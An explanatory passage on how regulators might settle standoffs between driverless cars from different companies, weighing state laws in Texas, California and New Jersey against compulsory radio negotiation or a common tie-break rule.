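Standards bodies are developing message formats that cars from different companies could use to negotiate, but cities may not be free to require them. In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles (The Texas Tribune, 2026), so Austin could not require the three companies there to use the formats. State rules were due to take effect in May 2026.

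A California law that Motor1 described as taking effect in summer 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The state can use these notices when deciding whether to revoke a company's permit. A New Jersey bill described in Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) would require cameras and at least two additional sensors. These penalties and sensor requirements apply to one company's cars at a time and do not establish which of two cars should reverse when both have obeyed the law.

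The case for a requirement is that no company can solve this alone. A convention works only if both cars follow it, and a company has little reason to make its cars yield more often if competitors' cars will take advantage. People stuck behind a standoff bear much of the delay and have no say in either company's software.

A compulsory radio link would add equipment and create a new way to deceive a car. Fang and colleagues name privacy and cybersecurity as obstacles to using their planner on open roads, because the cars exchange their plans. Cars would still need to cope with cyclists, human drivers and failed radios, so the link could not replace cautious driving. Requiring the link early might also lock in a poor protocol before anyone knows how common standoffs are.

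A common tie-break rule would be easier to justify than compulsory negotiation by radio. Regulators could require, for instance, that on a narrow street the car with the nearer gap behind it reverses, and that the car heading downhill reverses if the gaps are equally near. Such a rule needs no radio, and human drivers can learn it. However, the two cars may judge the gaps differently, and a short radio message could then settle which one reverses. By having companies report their standoffs and test their cars against each other's, regulators could find out whether this happens often enough to justify requiring radios.
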